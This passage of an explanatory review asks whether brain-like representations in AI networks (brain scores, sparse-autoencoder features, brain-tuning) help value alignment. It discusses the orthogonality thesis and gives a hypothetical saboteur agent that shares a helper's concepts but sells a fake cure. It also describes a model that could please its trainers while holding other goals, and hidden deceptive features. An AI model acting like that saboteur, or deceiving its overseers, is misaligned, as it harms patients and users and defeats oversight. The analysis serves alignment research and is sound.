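0.25 − 0.75 ≤ r ≤ 0.25 + 0.75

The correlation between readability and brain match could be anything from −0.5 to 1. *Alignment between Brains and AI* found that more capable models match the brain better, which would suggest that more brain-like models are less readable, but the two studies used different models, brain data and scores. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure readability and brain scores in the same networks, and compare networks that are equally accurate.

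In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) came closest to connecting the two. They applied an earlier automatic version of the readability test to artificial units and brain data. The brain data came from 449 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, 159 neurons in a macaque face region, and fMRI scans of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. In each data set, they compared single units with combinations of units, and they found these combinations by grouping images that produced similar activity.

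The combinations were more readable than single units in the artificial network and single neurons or voxels in the brains. In the macaques, some combinations responded to recognisable categories such as faces, round objects or keyboard keys. So even if every unit of an artificial network behaved exactly like a neuron in this part of the brain, someone who looked at the units one by one would miss much of what they represent. The method may account for some of the difference, because combinations were also more readable than single units in untrained networks.

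The comparison with the face region does suggest one link between readability and brain-likeness. It used 400 networks trained to compress pictures and reconstruct them from a small number of units. Some of these networks are more disentangled than others, meaning that their units represent separate properties of the picture rather than mixtures of properties. An earlier study had found that individual units in the more disentangled networks matched individual neurons better, and Klindt and colleagues confirmed this. They also found that the more readable a neuron is, the more closely it tends to match a single unit of the best network.

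This is evidence that networks with separate, nameable units can be more brain-like. But the result depends on a score that pairs single units with single neurons. Linear predictivity ignores rotation, so it could not have shown this. Here too, combinations of neurons matched the disentangled networks better than single neurons did.

### Naming the features that predict the brain

The evidence from language models is more encouraging. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, asked how much of a model's success at predicting the brain comes from information that people can name. They used fMRI recordings of seven people listening to stories, and activity from one layer of LLaMA2-7B, a language model from 2023. As an alternative to the model's activity, they used 65 properties of meaning, such as taste, motion, fear and benefit.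 Four other language models rated how strongly each word in the stories had each property, given the words around it. Earlier work had checked such ratings against the judgments of 921 people.

They predicted each voxel's response in three ways: from the LLaMA activity (L), from the 65 properties (S), and from both together (L+S). The squared correlation r² between predictions and recordings estimates the share of the variance that each explains. The part that L and S share is

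shared = r²(L) + r²(S) − r²(L+S)

Averaged over the whole brain, the shared part is 0.039 + 0.028 − 0.039 = 0.028. That is 71 per cent of what the LLaMA activity explains, or 98 per cent of what the properties explain. Some of the 29 per cent that only LLaMA explains may be due to its longer context, since it had at least 256 preceding words while the ratings used a window of only ten.

So 65 named properties can match most of this layer's ability to predict brain activity. That is impressive, given that LLaMA's activity is much harder to interpret. But the layer explains only 3.9 per cent of the variance in the recordings. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict, and some is brain activity that neither the layer nor the properties account for. Kolling and Toneva also point out that they tested only one layer of one model and two of the four models that rated the words belong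 to the same family as LLaMA.

The overlap doesn't show whether LLaMA has readable units for the 65 properties, because the regression would produce the same overlap if the properties were spread over thousands of units.

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to look for readable features inside Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. The autoencoder re-expressed the 2,304 numbers in one layer's activity as a small number of active features out of about 32,000. Researchers can often name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. The brain data came from eight people who listened to 200 sentences in a high-resolution scanner.

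For each voxel, Lepori and colleagues selected the features that best predicted its responses. An average of about 18 features per voxel gave predictions nearly as accurate as those from the full activity. Many of the features had clear topics, such as scenery, emotions or public figures. As expected, voxels that respond more to abstract sentences responded less when the scenery feature was active. The method also identified a previously unexplained group of voxels that responded to sentences about people. In the five participants with the clearest pattern, 80 per cent of the voxels that followed it closely were in a region linked to thinking about other people's minds.

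Reading the features also revealed less interesting reasons for a good prediction. One of the two most common features mainly tracks how many tokens, the pieces into which a language model divides text, a sentence contains. All the sentences had the same number of words, but rare words often split into several tokens, so the feature partly measures how rare the words are. For voxels that respond to difficult sentences, the probabilities the model assigned to the words were enough to predict activity without its features. A brain score alone would not have distinguished these cases from ones in which the model and the brain represent a sentence's meaning in similar ways.

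Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used sparse autoencoders with two other models and sorted the features into types. The features about meaning alone recovered 94 per cent of the best prediction. The researchers also used earlier neuroscience to predict where in the brain different kinds of meaning should matter most, and their results largely agreed. The features about meaning help people say what kind of information predicts brain activity, but there were about 6,700 of them, so they don't make the model simple.

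### Why this is not the whole mechanism

These results make a brain score easier to interpret, but they don't show that people understand the language model. Most of the model has little to do with the prediction. Lepori and colleagues found that the prediction relied mainly on the first 128 of about 32,000 features, which are the most general. The model also uses the other features. A feature for a rare programming error, for example, would be useless for predicting how someone responds to a story but essential for explaining how the model writes code.

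Knowing what the features stand for also doesn't explain how the model computes with them. An engineer who reads the number 6 in a register of the microprocessor still doesn't know how the chip added 5 and 1. Similarly, a feature for people may show that a model has represented a person at a particular layer, but not how earlier layers detected the person or how later ones use that information. To find out, researchers have to trace the connections between features, change some of them, and check whether the output changes as they expect.

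Critics object that the features sparse autoencoders find may not be the ones the model uses. Lepori and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for their purpose, since they only need features that people can interpret and that predict brain activity. That reply is reasonable for neuroscientists, but not for someone trying to understand the model, who needs to know which features it uses. Guo and colleagues did replace groups of features with their average values, but they call this a coarse intervention and do not claim a full causal explanation.

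It is also unclear how much brain-likeness contributes to these results. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to interpret language models without brain data, and the method works the same way whatever a model's brain score is. To show that brain-likeness helps, researchers would have to show that sparse autoencoders find more readable features in models that match the brain better. Sparse autoencoders also don't always help. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues tried two kinds on a vision model and found no systematic gain in readability over the original units.

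Brain data might still help investigators decide where to look first. If the data pick out a model's broadest features, investigators could use those features to get a rough overview. But the features that matter most for value alignment could well be rare ones, such as a feature that is active only when the model is hiding something from its user.

### Building networks to be readable

Other researchers make a network readable while they train it, instead of trying to interpret it afterwards. Some borrow ideas from the brain to do so. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training. They give each unit a position in space and penalise long connections. In simplified form, the penalty is

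λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|

where d_ij is the distance between units i and j, w_ij is the weight of their connection, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Long nerve fibres are costly for a brain too, because they take up space and energy. The method also lets units swap places during training, so that those that work together can end up close to each other. Most connections shrink towards zero. In small networks trained on formulas with several independent parts, the remaining connections formed separate groups that people could see in a drawing of the network. But the tasks were very simple compared with what a language model does.

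*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski et al., 2025) applies brain-inspired ideas to a language model. The model's units interact locally, like neurons, and only a small share of them are active at once. Its short-term memory is stored in the connections between units, which strengthen when the units at both ends are active together. Kosowski and colleagues found individual connections that strengthen when the text is about a particular concept, and they report that the model performs about as well as GPT-2, an older language model, at the same size. These results are promising, but a few connections with clear meanings don't explain how the model produces a sentence. The design also combines several brain-like features, so it is hard to tell which of them helps.

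OpenAI researchers produced readable circuits without using brain data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with nearly all weights forced to zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed the parts of the model that the task didn't require. In one task, the model has to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One unit detects the opening mark, and another registers which kind it is. An attention head then copies the kind to the point where the closing mark belongs. This circuit was enough to do the task on its own, and the full network failed at the task when the circuit was removed.

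That is close to the kind of explanation Jonas and Kording wanted for the microprocessor, but it covers only a tiny part of what even a small language model does. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But sparse models are much less efficient to train, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

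The earlier example of a face unit and an outdoor unit shows why sparse connections can make a layer easier to read. Suppose a later unit's output depends only on whether the picture contains a face. That unit needs one connection to the face unit, with a weight of 1. If the layer contains the two rotated mixtures instead, the later unit needs a connection to each, with weights of 0.71. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so the penalty in ridge regression favours neither layer. But the mixtures need twice as many connections, and the absolute weights add up to 1.41 instead of 1. Training that penalises connections therefore favours the readable layer.

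This only works if the network's later steps use concepts that people have names for. If a later unit used exactly the mixture u, a single connection to u would incur a smaller penalty than connections to both the face and outdoor units. The penalty favours units that simplify the network's own calculation, and people may or may not recognise them.

The evidence that sparse activity makes a network easier to interpret is weaker than the evidence for sparse connections. In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit is active and how easily people can interpret it, although they had expected units that are active for only a few images to be easier. Their networks were not designed to be sparse, so the Dragon Hatchling's sparse activity could still make it easier to interpret, but this needs to be tested separately.

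Locality seems less important than sparse connections, since Gao and colleagues trained readable networks without it. If every distance in the modular training penalty were the same, the penalty would become an ordinary one on connections. Different distances may encourage a network to form separate modules, and they place related units together, which could make a large network much easier to read. But software can also rearrange the units of a sparse network after training, so some of the benefit may come from how the network is displayed.

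Sparse connections alone are not enough to make a network understandable. The average neuron in the fly's brain makes about 360 synapses, so it can connect to at most 0.3 per cent of the others, yet neuroscientists have explained only some of the fly's circuits. Besides sparsity, Gao and colleagues had very simple tasks and complete freedom to remove parts. To find out whether brain-like features make sparse networks easier to understand, researchers would have to train equally capable sparse networks with and without those features and measure how much of each network people can explain.

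## Why sharing human concepts does not settle a system's goals

A network could have features that people can name, represent things as similar whenever people do, and still pursue goals that nobody wants. Its representations determine what it can distinguish, such as a frightened person from a calm one. Whether it tries to frighten people or calm them depends on how it ranks those outcomes.

### Two agents with one encoder

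An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a representation. Suppose two agents that give medical advice share an encoder, which describes each outcome for a patient with three numbers: the change in the patient's health (h), the change in their savings (s), and the change in how well they understand their illness (u). One agent, the helper, ranks outcomes by

V = 3h + s + 2u

The other agent, the saboteur, ranks them by −V. Each chooses the action whose outcome it ranks highest.

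| Action | Health h | Savings s | Understanding u | Helper's ranking V | Saboteur's ranking −V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend a proven treatment | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Give no advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell a fake cure | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −3.8 | 3.8 |

The helper recommends the treatment and the saboteur sells the fake cure, but the encoder's activity is the same in both agents for every outcome. A brain score for the encoder depends only on this activity and the brain data, so any scoring method gives both agents the same score. If the encoder matched a human brain perfectly, both would get a perfect score. The encoder's features are also equally easy to read in both agents.

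An experimenter could also examine a later unit, which holds V in the helper and −V in the saboteur. Linear predictivity would still be the same for both agents, because a regression weight can be negative. If a voxel's response is 0.5 × V, a weight of 0.5 predicts it from the helper and a weight of −0.5 predicts it from the saboteur, with the same ridge penalty. RSA with Euclidean distance would also give both agents the same score, because the treatment and the fake cure are 7.8 apart in each. Checking the sign of the weight would identify this saboteur, but not one that calculates V exactly as the helper does and then picks the action with the lowest value.

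The example proves that such a pair is possible, but not how often training would produce one. In practice, an agent's goal probably affects its representations to some degree. For example, an agent trained only to increase patients' savings might never learn to represent their understanding, and it could not pursue something it does not represent. A missing concept can therefore rule out some goals, but a full set of human concepts rules out very few, since a fraudster needs those concepts as much as a doctor does.

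### Understanding people without caring about them

The best-known form of this idea is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A brilliant planner might want only to count the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically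 possible.

The thesis is about intelligence, so applying it to human concepts requires the additional premise that an agent can fully grasp what cruelty is without wanting to avoid it. This follows if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Some philosophers disagree, and think that anyone who completely understood a moral fact would be motivated by it. One of Bostrom's replies is that a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts. That reply is weaker here, because a system with human concepts might well have the faculty. He also replies that a stronger desire could override any motivation that comes from understanding, and this still works for a system with human concepts.

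Bostrom's thesis concerns which goals a system could have, not which goals a real system is likely to have. Bensinger (2013), in *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, argues that bad goals are a practical danger even in a system that understands people very well. He was answering critics who held that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also know what its makers meant, so they would only need to tell it to be friendly. Bensinger replies that a superintelligence would certainly understand human values accurately, but its actions depend on its utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes, and that formula need not refer to its knowledge of those values.

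*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older essay that Bensinger builds on, gives an example of a formula that goes wrong. An imaginary wish-granting machine has a button for users who regret their wish, and its settings strongly favour futures in which nobody presses the button. A burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button, and this outcome scores highly under the machine's settings because the button was not pressed.

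A system intelligent enough to see that its goals are mistaken would not necessarily correct them. Bensinger considers a "seed AI", an early system that rewrites itself until it becomes superintelligent. Its programmers have to write its goals before either they or the system fully understand human values. They could add an instruction to become friendly later, but they would also have to write the test for what counts as friendly. If that test were slightly wrong, the later system would know this but have no reason to correct it. A comment on Bensinger's essay suggests that a system's knowledge will improve faster than its goals, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, but nothing comparable happens to a system that doesn't value people's welfare.

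Bensinger's premise about hand-written goals fits today's language models badly, because developers train these models instead of writing a utility function. In one method, Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles and its judgments become training data, so its understanding of a word like "honest" helps to shape its behaviour. Critics of the essay also point out that current models generally do what users mean, and don't merely predict it. This is good evidence that human concepts make it easier to train a model to behave well. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because training rewards behaviour. A model with some other goal would earn the same rewards if it understood what its trainers wanted and had a reason to please them.

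### Finding what a human value refers to

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a difficulty that comes before any question of motivation. People mostly care about things they infer, such as whether a missing friend is alive and happy, and they may never learn the answer. Wentworth calls these latent variables in a person's model of the world. To serve that person, an AI has to find out what the variables correspond to in reality, or in its own model. Sometimes they correspond to nothing, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

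In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where they notice mass graves in news reports, but they cannot notice killings that no picture shows. So the AI concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

This argument rests on the premise that human values are about things in people's models of the world, and it is most troubling if an AI's model divides the world up differently. A 2021 follow-up, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, notes that this framing assumes an AI learns human values or receives them from its makers. Under that assumption, the pointers problem is a reason to want human-like representations, because if an AI already has a variable that closely matches what people mean by happiness, its makers can point to that variable.

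They still have to point to the right variable. Suppose an encoder has one feature for whether a person is happy (H) and another for whether the person looks happy (L), and that the two agree in every case that people rate. The ratings then fit the goal H, the goal L and every mixture

aH + (1 − a)L

equally well. When a patient hides their misery, H is 0 and L is 1, so an agent that learned H sees a problem and an agent that learned L sees none. Both features are ordinary human concepts, and a more human-like encoder would probably represent both of them better.

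*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the term "underdetermination" for this kind of difficulty, in which many different sets of values fit the same behaviour. The paper treats the AI's task as inferring a person's values from what they do, and assumes that the AI aims to maximise whatever values it infers. This assumption is a reasonable way to isolate the learning problem, but it excludes an AI that infers a person's values and deliberately works against them.

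### Would a complete match include the brain's values?

A defender of brain-like AI could object that the helper and the saboteur share only an encoder, whereas a brain also assigns value to things, has innate drives, and turns these into action. If a system matched a human brain in all of this, it would want what a human wants.

The objection is valid within limits. Bostrom accepts a version of it. He grants that a sufficiently faithful digital copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motivations, although copying or later enhancements could easily corrupt them. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that other combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

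But current brain scores are far from showing such a match. Höfling and colleagues scored only visual areas, as did Wang and colleagues, and Feather and colleagues' metamer study added auditory ones. Lepori and colleagues found a match with a region for thinking about other people's minds, but this doesn't help because the saboteur also understands other people's minds well. Kolling and Toneva's whole-brain average presumably includes some areas involved in valuing things, but it comes from people listening to stories, who had no choices to make.

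An average over many regions can also hide a complete failure in a few. If a model scores 0.6 in 95 regions for seeing, hearing and language, and 0 in five regions that assign value, its average is 0.57. Few people would guess from this number that the model had missed everything relevant to its goals.

A proper test would record activity in people's reward-related brain regions while they made choices that mattered to them. Researchers would then look for a matching signal in the model, check that it has the right sign, and alter it to see whether the model's choices change as a person's would. Donoso's brain-based reward would at least use data from the relevant regions.

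### Learning values from human ratings

Even if shared concepts don't give a system human values, they may make those values much easier to teach. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or buying a coffee. They asked 200 people in the United States how similar the actions in each pair were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness.

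The researchers then built simple learning agents. Each agent used one of 20 language models to judge which actions were alike. These similarity judgments stayed fixed, and the agent learned only how good each action was. In the learning phase, it made 1,000 choices, each from ten actions drawn from a set of 25. After every choice, it received a reward close to the average human rating for the chosen action. It then chose among another 25 actions it had never tried, without further feedback. Wynn and colleagues recorded the average rating of the chosen actions and counted the bad choices, meaning those rated below 50.

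In their theoretical analysis, which also covers a common form of kernel regression, an agent predicts the ratings of new actions by

ŷ = K\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the ratings it has received, K contains the similarities among the actions it has tried, and K\* contains the similarities between those actions and the new ones. With a single rated action, and similarities that run up to 1, the prediction is just similarity times rating. Say that stealing a quarter gets −40, counted from the neutral point of 50, and that the agent considers refusing to pay a taxi driver 0.8 similar to it. The agent predicts −32 and avoids cheating the driver without having to try it first.

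An agent that judged the similarity of actions by the length of their descriptions would learn the wrong lesson from the penalty for theft. The description of the theft has 38 characters, that of buying a coffee has 47, and that of refusing to pay the taxi has 55, so the penalty would discourage the agent from buying coffee more than from cheating the driver.

Correlations between the language models' similarity judgments and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Agents with more human-like judgments did better on unfamiliar actions. For morality, representational alignment had a correlation of 0.63 with the average rating and −0.69 with the number of bad choices. Eight of the other nine scales showed the same pattern. The exception was how difficult an action is, perhaps because this varies so much from person to person.

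In the learning phase, better-matched agents earned higher average ratings, but for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty they also made slightly more bad choices, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.22. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices were only just below the cutoff, while severely bad ones were much rarer. This is a reasonable defence because severe mistakes matter more, but they offered it after seeing the results.

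Two further tests suggest that the similarity judgments themselves made the difference. When the researchers shifted each model's judgments gradually towards the human ones, every agent improved on every measure. They also compared agents that used the human judgments directly with agents that compared actions by length:

| Similarity used to learn morality | Bad choices per 1,000 while learning | Bad choices per 1,000 on new actions |
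| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgments | 38 | 18 |
| Length of description | 594 | 438 |

So human-like representations can make learning both faster and safer. But in this experiment the agents were built to maximise people's ratings, and they received these after every choice in the learning phase. The representations helped the agents use the information about values that people gave them.

Human similarity judgments would have helped agents learn the opposite values too. If every rating in y changes sign, every prediction in ŷ also changes sign and is just as accurate. After a reward of +40 for the theft, the agent would predict +32 for cheating the taxi driver. A control experiment by Wynn and colleagues came close to testing this by rewarding agents for choosing actions with long descriptions. In the learning phase, agents with human similarity judgments averaged 70 out of 100 on this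 arbitrary task, compared with 80 for agents that compared lengths. The researchers accordingly describe representational alignment as "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment.

Nine chat models also did the task, reading the earlier rewards as text and picking an action. More human-like models still did better, but the correlations were only 0.10 with the average reward and −0.16 with immoral choices. Most models averaged less than one immoral choice, presumably because their developers had already trained them on human preferences. The task was too easy for these models to show much about the effect of representations.

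### Risks of a partial match

Making a system's representations more human-like could also do harm. People may trust such a system more, which Wynn and colleagues count among the benefits. But people who judged the two medical agents by their shared encoder would trust the saboteur as much as the helper. A better grasp of human concepts would also make the saboteur more effective at sabotage.

A system that represents things partly as people do might do worse than one that represents them very differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a study of learning from a few examples, in which models whose representations were very similar to people's, or very different, did better than models in between. In simulations by Wynn and colleagues, agents with badly distorted similarity judgments did worse than a standard method that learns about each action separately, because each rating misled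 the agents about other actions. These simulations probably exaggerate how much a good match helps. The undistorted similarity judgments came from the actions' morality scores, so an agent that knew which actions were alike already knew a lot about their morality.

A higher similarity score may also reflect a superficial change. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that most vision models in one study matched human similarity judgments poorly until researchers applied a learned linear transformation to the models' representations. Such a transformation can be useful, but if it only re-expresses a finished network's output, it does not change what the network was trained to do.

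Recent work shows that a language model's representations do matter for how its values change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 49 values, one at a time, and tested how each training run affected 66 values in more than 11,000 dilemmas. For example, if a model sided with honesty in 60 per cent of the relevant dilemmas before it was trained on kindness and in 80 per cent afterwards, the effect scored 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to 100 per cent.

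Liu and colleagues tried to predict these scores before training. For each value, they compared a model's internal activity during answers that support the value with its activity during answers that oppose it. Values with similar differences in activity tended to change together. The best predictions from internal activity had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions from written descriptions of the values. A developer who relies on what the words mean may therefore badly misjudge the effects of training. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

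The models also organised the values in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 between them. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people organise values the same way. Researchers could ask people which values go together, compare their answers with each model's internal activity, and see whether training has fewer unwelcome side effects in the models that match people best.

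## Experiments linking brain similarity to ability, robustness and behaviour

Although a saboteur could share all of a helper's concepts, models with higher brain scores might still behave better in practice. The best way to find out is to change a model's brain score, keep everything else as similar as possible, and then test the model. Comparing existing models is easier, but the results are harder to interpret because the models also differ in many other ways.

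### Training language models to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, deliberately lowered the brain scores of three small language models: BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter one word at a time and of six people reading stories from a radio show.

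Each model had two training objectives. The first was ordinary language modelling, which means predicting hidden or upcoming words in the text that the participants had read. For the second, the researchers attached a small extra component, the brain-mapping head, which tried to predict the participants' voxels from the model's activity. Both objectives contribute to a single loss:

L = 0.1 × L_words + 10 × L_brain

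L_words is high when the model predicts words badly. L_brain is the average of −r² across voxels, where r is the correlation between a voxel's predicted and recorded responses. The head learns by changing its weights to lower L_brain. The software reverses the sign of this training signal where the head joins the model, so the model's own weights change in the direction that raises L_brain. As the head learns to use information about the brain, training removes that information from the model. L_brain uses r² so that the model is trained towards a correlation of zero. A correlation of −1 would be as informative as a correlation of 1, because a regression can flip the sign.

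This procedure could damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain, such as further training on very little text while two parts of the system are trained toward opposing goals. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained control models in the same way, but shuffled the fMRI images so that each was paired with the wrong text and the head could not learn a real relationship between them. They accepted a comparison only if both models predicted words about equally well and the control had a significantly higher brain score. With BERT and the Harry Potter recordings, they obtained such a pair for six of the eight participants.

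The researchers then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 datasets about grammar, word forms, meaning, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. In each test, a simple classifier used only the model's internal activity to answer a question, such as whether a sentence says "the cucumber was hurled" or wrongly "the cucumber were hurled". The control models won significantly more often overall. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the Harry Potter recordings (p = 0.055), and results were inconsistent for the radio stories, where the training had lowered the brain scores less.

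Merlin and Toneva conclude that a language model needs its match with the brain to stay linguistically competent, but the evidence also fits a more modest explanation. They trained on voxels from brain regions that process language, where activity presumably depends on grammar and meaning. If training removes everything in a model that helps predict those voxels, it will remove some of the model's information about grammar and meaning, and a classifier that looks for this information will do worse. The shuffled control rules out damage from the training procedure, but a control model had no real information to remove. A stricter control would remove other information that depends on the text, such as the spelling of each word, and check whether the model's scores fall as much.

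The models with low brain scores still predicted the words of unseen passages about as well as the controls did, so a large fall in brain score need not impair even a basic language ability. The tests measured linguistic competence, not honesty, harmfulness or goals.

### Training models towards the brain

Brain-tuning is further training that makes a model's activity predict brain recordings better. Merlin and Toneva brain-tuned the same three models by leaving out the sign reversal. The brain-tuned models beat the shuffled controls in every combination of model and recordings, most clearly on grammar and meaning.

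The comparison with the original model, before any further training, is more useful to a developer. The brain-tuned version did better in most settings, but the original did better in some. Training on a single chapter may slightly damage a model, so part of brain-tuning's advantage over the controls could come from limiting that damage. Merlin and Toneva also cite a 2025 study by Omer Moussa and colleagues, in which brain-tuning a speech model made it substantially better at tasks about meaning. Brain recordings can therefore help a model with language, at least when the model is small or works with speech.

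In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), Karpov, Cho and colleagues used brain recordings more closely related to human values. Participants read short scenarios describing moral, immoral or neutral actions and rated each action from 1 to 4 while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained four language models, with between 108 million and 864 million weights, to predict this activity, to judge whether everyday actions are acceptable by common-sense standards (using questions from the ETHICS benchmark), or to do both.

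Adding the scans did not reliably improve the answers. RoBERTa, a model with 355 million weights, averaged 80.6 per cent on the standard test after training on ETHICS and the scans, and 79.0 per cent after training on ETHICS alone. DeBERTa, the largest model, averaged 52.9 per cent with the scans and 64.1 per cent without them. Neither difference means much, because the results varied greatly between training runs and some of the averages come from only three or four runs.

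The brain scores did not improve reliably either. DeBERTa's rose from 0.271 to 0.273 after training on both kinds of data, with a standard deviation of almost 0.1. In every other reported case, the score fell slightly. The models were also no better at predicting regions linked to moral judgement, language or thinking about other people's minds than at predicting visual regions, which Karpov and colleagues used as a control. Even the original scores may therefore have had little to do with morality, and could partly reflect the act of reading, which also engages the visual regions.

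Because the training didn't raise the brain scores, the study can't show what higher scores would do. The most likely remedy is more data, which Karpov and colleagues also recommend.

Even a successful version would not show what the model values, because ETHICS tests whether a model can tell which actions people condemn. The saboteur in the medical example would need the same knowledge to hide what it does. To learn about values, researchers would have to offer the brain-tuned model and the original a reward for harmful actions and compare what they choose.

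### Does better training raise brain scores?

Conversely, training a model for useful behaviour could raise its brain score. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) studied instruction-tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. They compared 8 basic language models with 17 instruction-tuned ones, using fMRI recordings from three groups of people who read or listened to sentences and stories.

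Instruction-tuning raised brain scores by a relative average of 6.2 per cent, but the absolute change was small. For example, LLaMA-13B scored 0.220, and Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned version of it, scored 0.229. Some of the larger models barely improved, possibly because they were already close to the noise ceiling.

To find out what caused the increase, Aw and colleagues trained two copies of a smaller LLaMA model on the same examples, but removed the instructions from one copy's data. Scores rose in both copies, but rose more in the copy trained with instructions. So part of the gain came from the extra text and part from learning to follow instructions.

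Instruction-tuning also makes a model more helpful, so brain scores and good behaviour become correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose five untuned models each have a brain score of 0.22 and refuse 20 per cent of harmful requests, while five tuned models each have a brain score of 0.23 and refuse 90 per cent. Brain score and refusals are then perfectly correlated. But if a developer raised an untuned model's brain score to 0.23 by brain-tuning it, the model might still refuse only 20 per cent.

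Model size is another possible shared cause. Across the models, brain scores correlated at 0.95 with size (on a logarithmic scale) and at 0.81 with performance on a broad test of world knowledge. Aw and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms encoding world knowledge also make a model's activity more like the brain's. But larger models usually know more. If size and knowledge had a correlation of 0.85 in these models, size alone would produce a correlation of about 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 between knowledge and brain scores. Aw and colleagues do show that size isn't the only factor, since Vicuna-13B scored higher than LLaMA-33B, a basic model more than twice as large, though the scores were very close (0.229 and 0.227).

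Instruction-tuning did not generally make the models more human-like in the one behaviour the researchers compared with human data. People take longer to read words they find hard or surprising, so the researchers checked whether the words each model had given a low probability were the ones that 179 people had read slowly. In half of the models, instruction-tuning made no difference to the match or reduced it. This is a narrow test, but it shows that a model's activity can become slightly more brain-like without its behaviour becoming more human-like in the same task.

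Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning raises brain scores at all. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which instruction-tuned LLaMA models, including Vicuna, predicted brain activity during reading no better than the base versions did.

Sourati and colleagues turned three language models into "experts" on each of six subjects, such as numbers, space or social life, either by further training or by adding an instruction to the prompt. They then tested whether each expert was especially good at predicting activity in the brain regions linked to its subject. The experts showed this tendency in all 18 combinations of model, method and fMRI data, and the effect was significant in 12 of them, but overall brain scores hardly changed. The results with prompts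 also mean that a model's brain score can depend on what the user asks it to do, as well as on its weights.

To separate brain-likeness from helpfulness, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same instructions, with helpful answers for one and subtly harmful answers for the other. If both copies' brain scores rose equally, researchers could not use those scores to tell which copy to trust.

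### Networks that are harder to fool

The strongest evidence that brain data can change what a network does comes from vision. An adversarial attack adds a small pattern τ to an image x so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker looks for the pattern that

maximises loss(f(x + τ), y), with every |τᵢ| ≤ ε

Here f is the network, y is the correct label, and τᵢ is the change to one pixel value. If ε is 3/255, no pixel value changes by more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 255. People hardly notice such a change, but it can make an ordinary network misclassify the image. A network is adversarially robust if it still classifies most attacked images correctly.

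Karpov and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joel Dapello and colleagues, who trained networks to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. The networks became more robust and behaved more like people. This was an intervention, so it is better evidence than a correlation across existing networks would be.

Later experiments with human recordings gave similar results. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, analysed networks that had learned to classify images while also matching fMRI activity from one of seven human visual regions. Networks matched to later regions, which help to recognise objects, were more robust than networks matched to primary visual cortex. Control networks trained on random signals, or on brain responses to the wrong images, did not become as robust. The extra robustness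 therefore depends on information about how the brain responds to each image, not just on the noise added to the training.

Nobody yet knows why brain data make networks more robust. One theory is that they make a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarser patterns. Shao and colleagues found that the more robust networks did rely more on the coarsest patterns, and on a middle range of detail that people need to recognise objects. Reliance on the middle range had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. The researchers then trained new networks to depend on these ranges by scrambling the rest of the detail in many of the training images. Favouring the middle range did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it, so the strong correlation had not identified the cause. Favouring coarse patterns helped a little, although it changed the networks' reliance on detail far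 more than brain data had.

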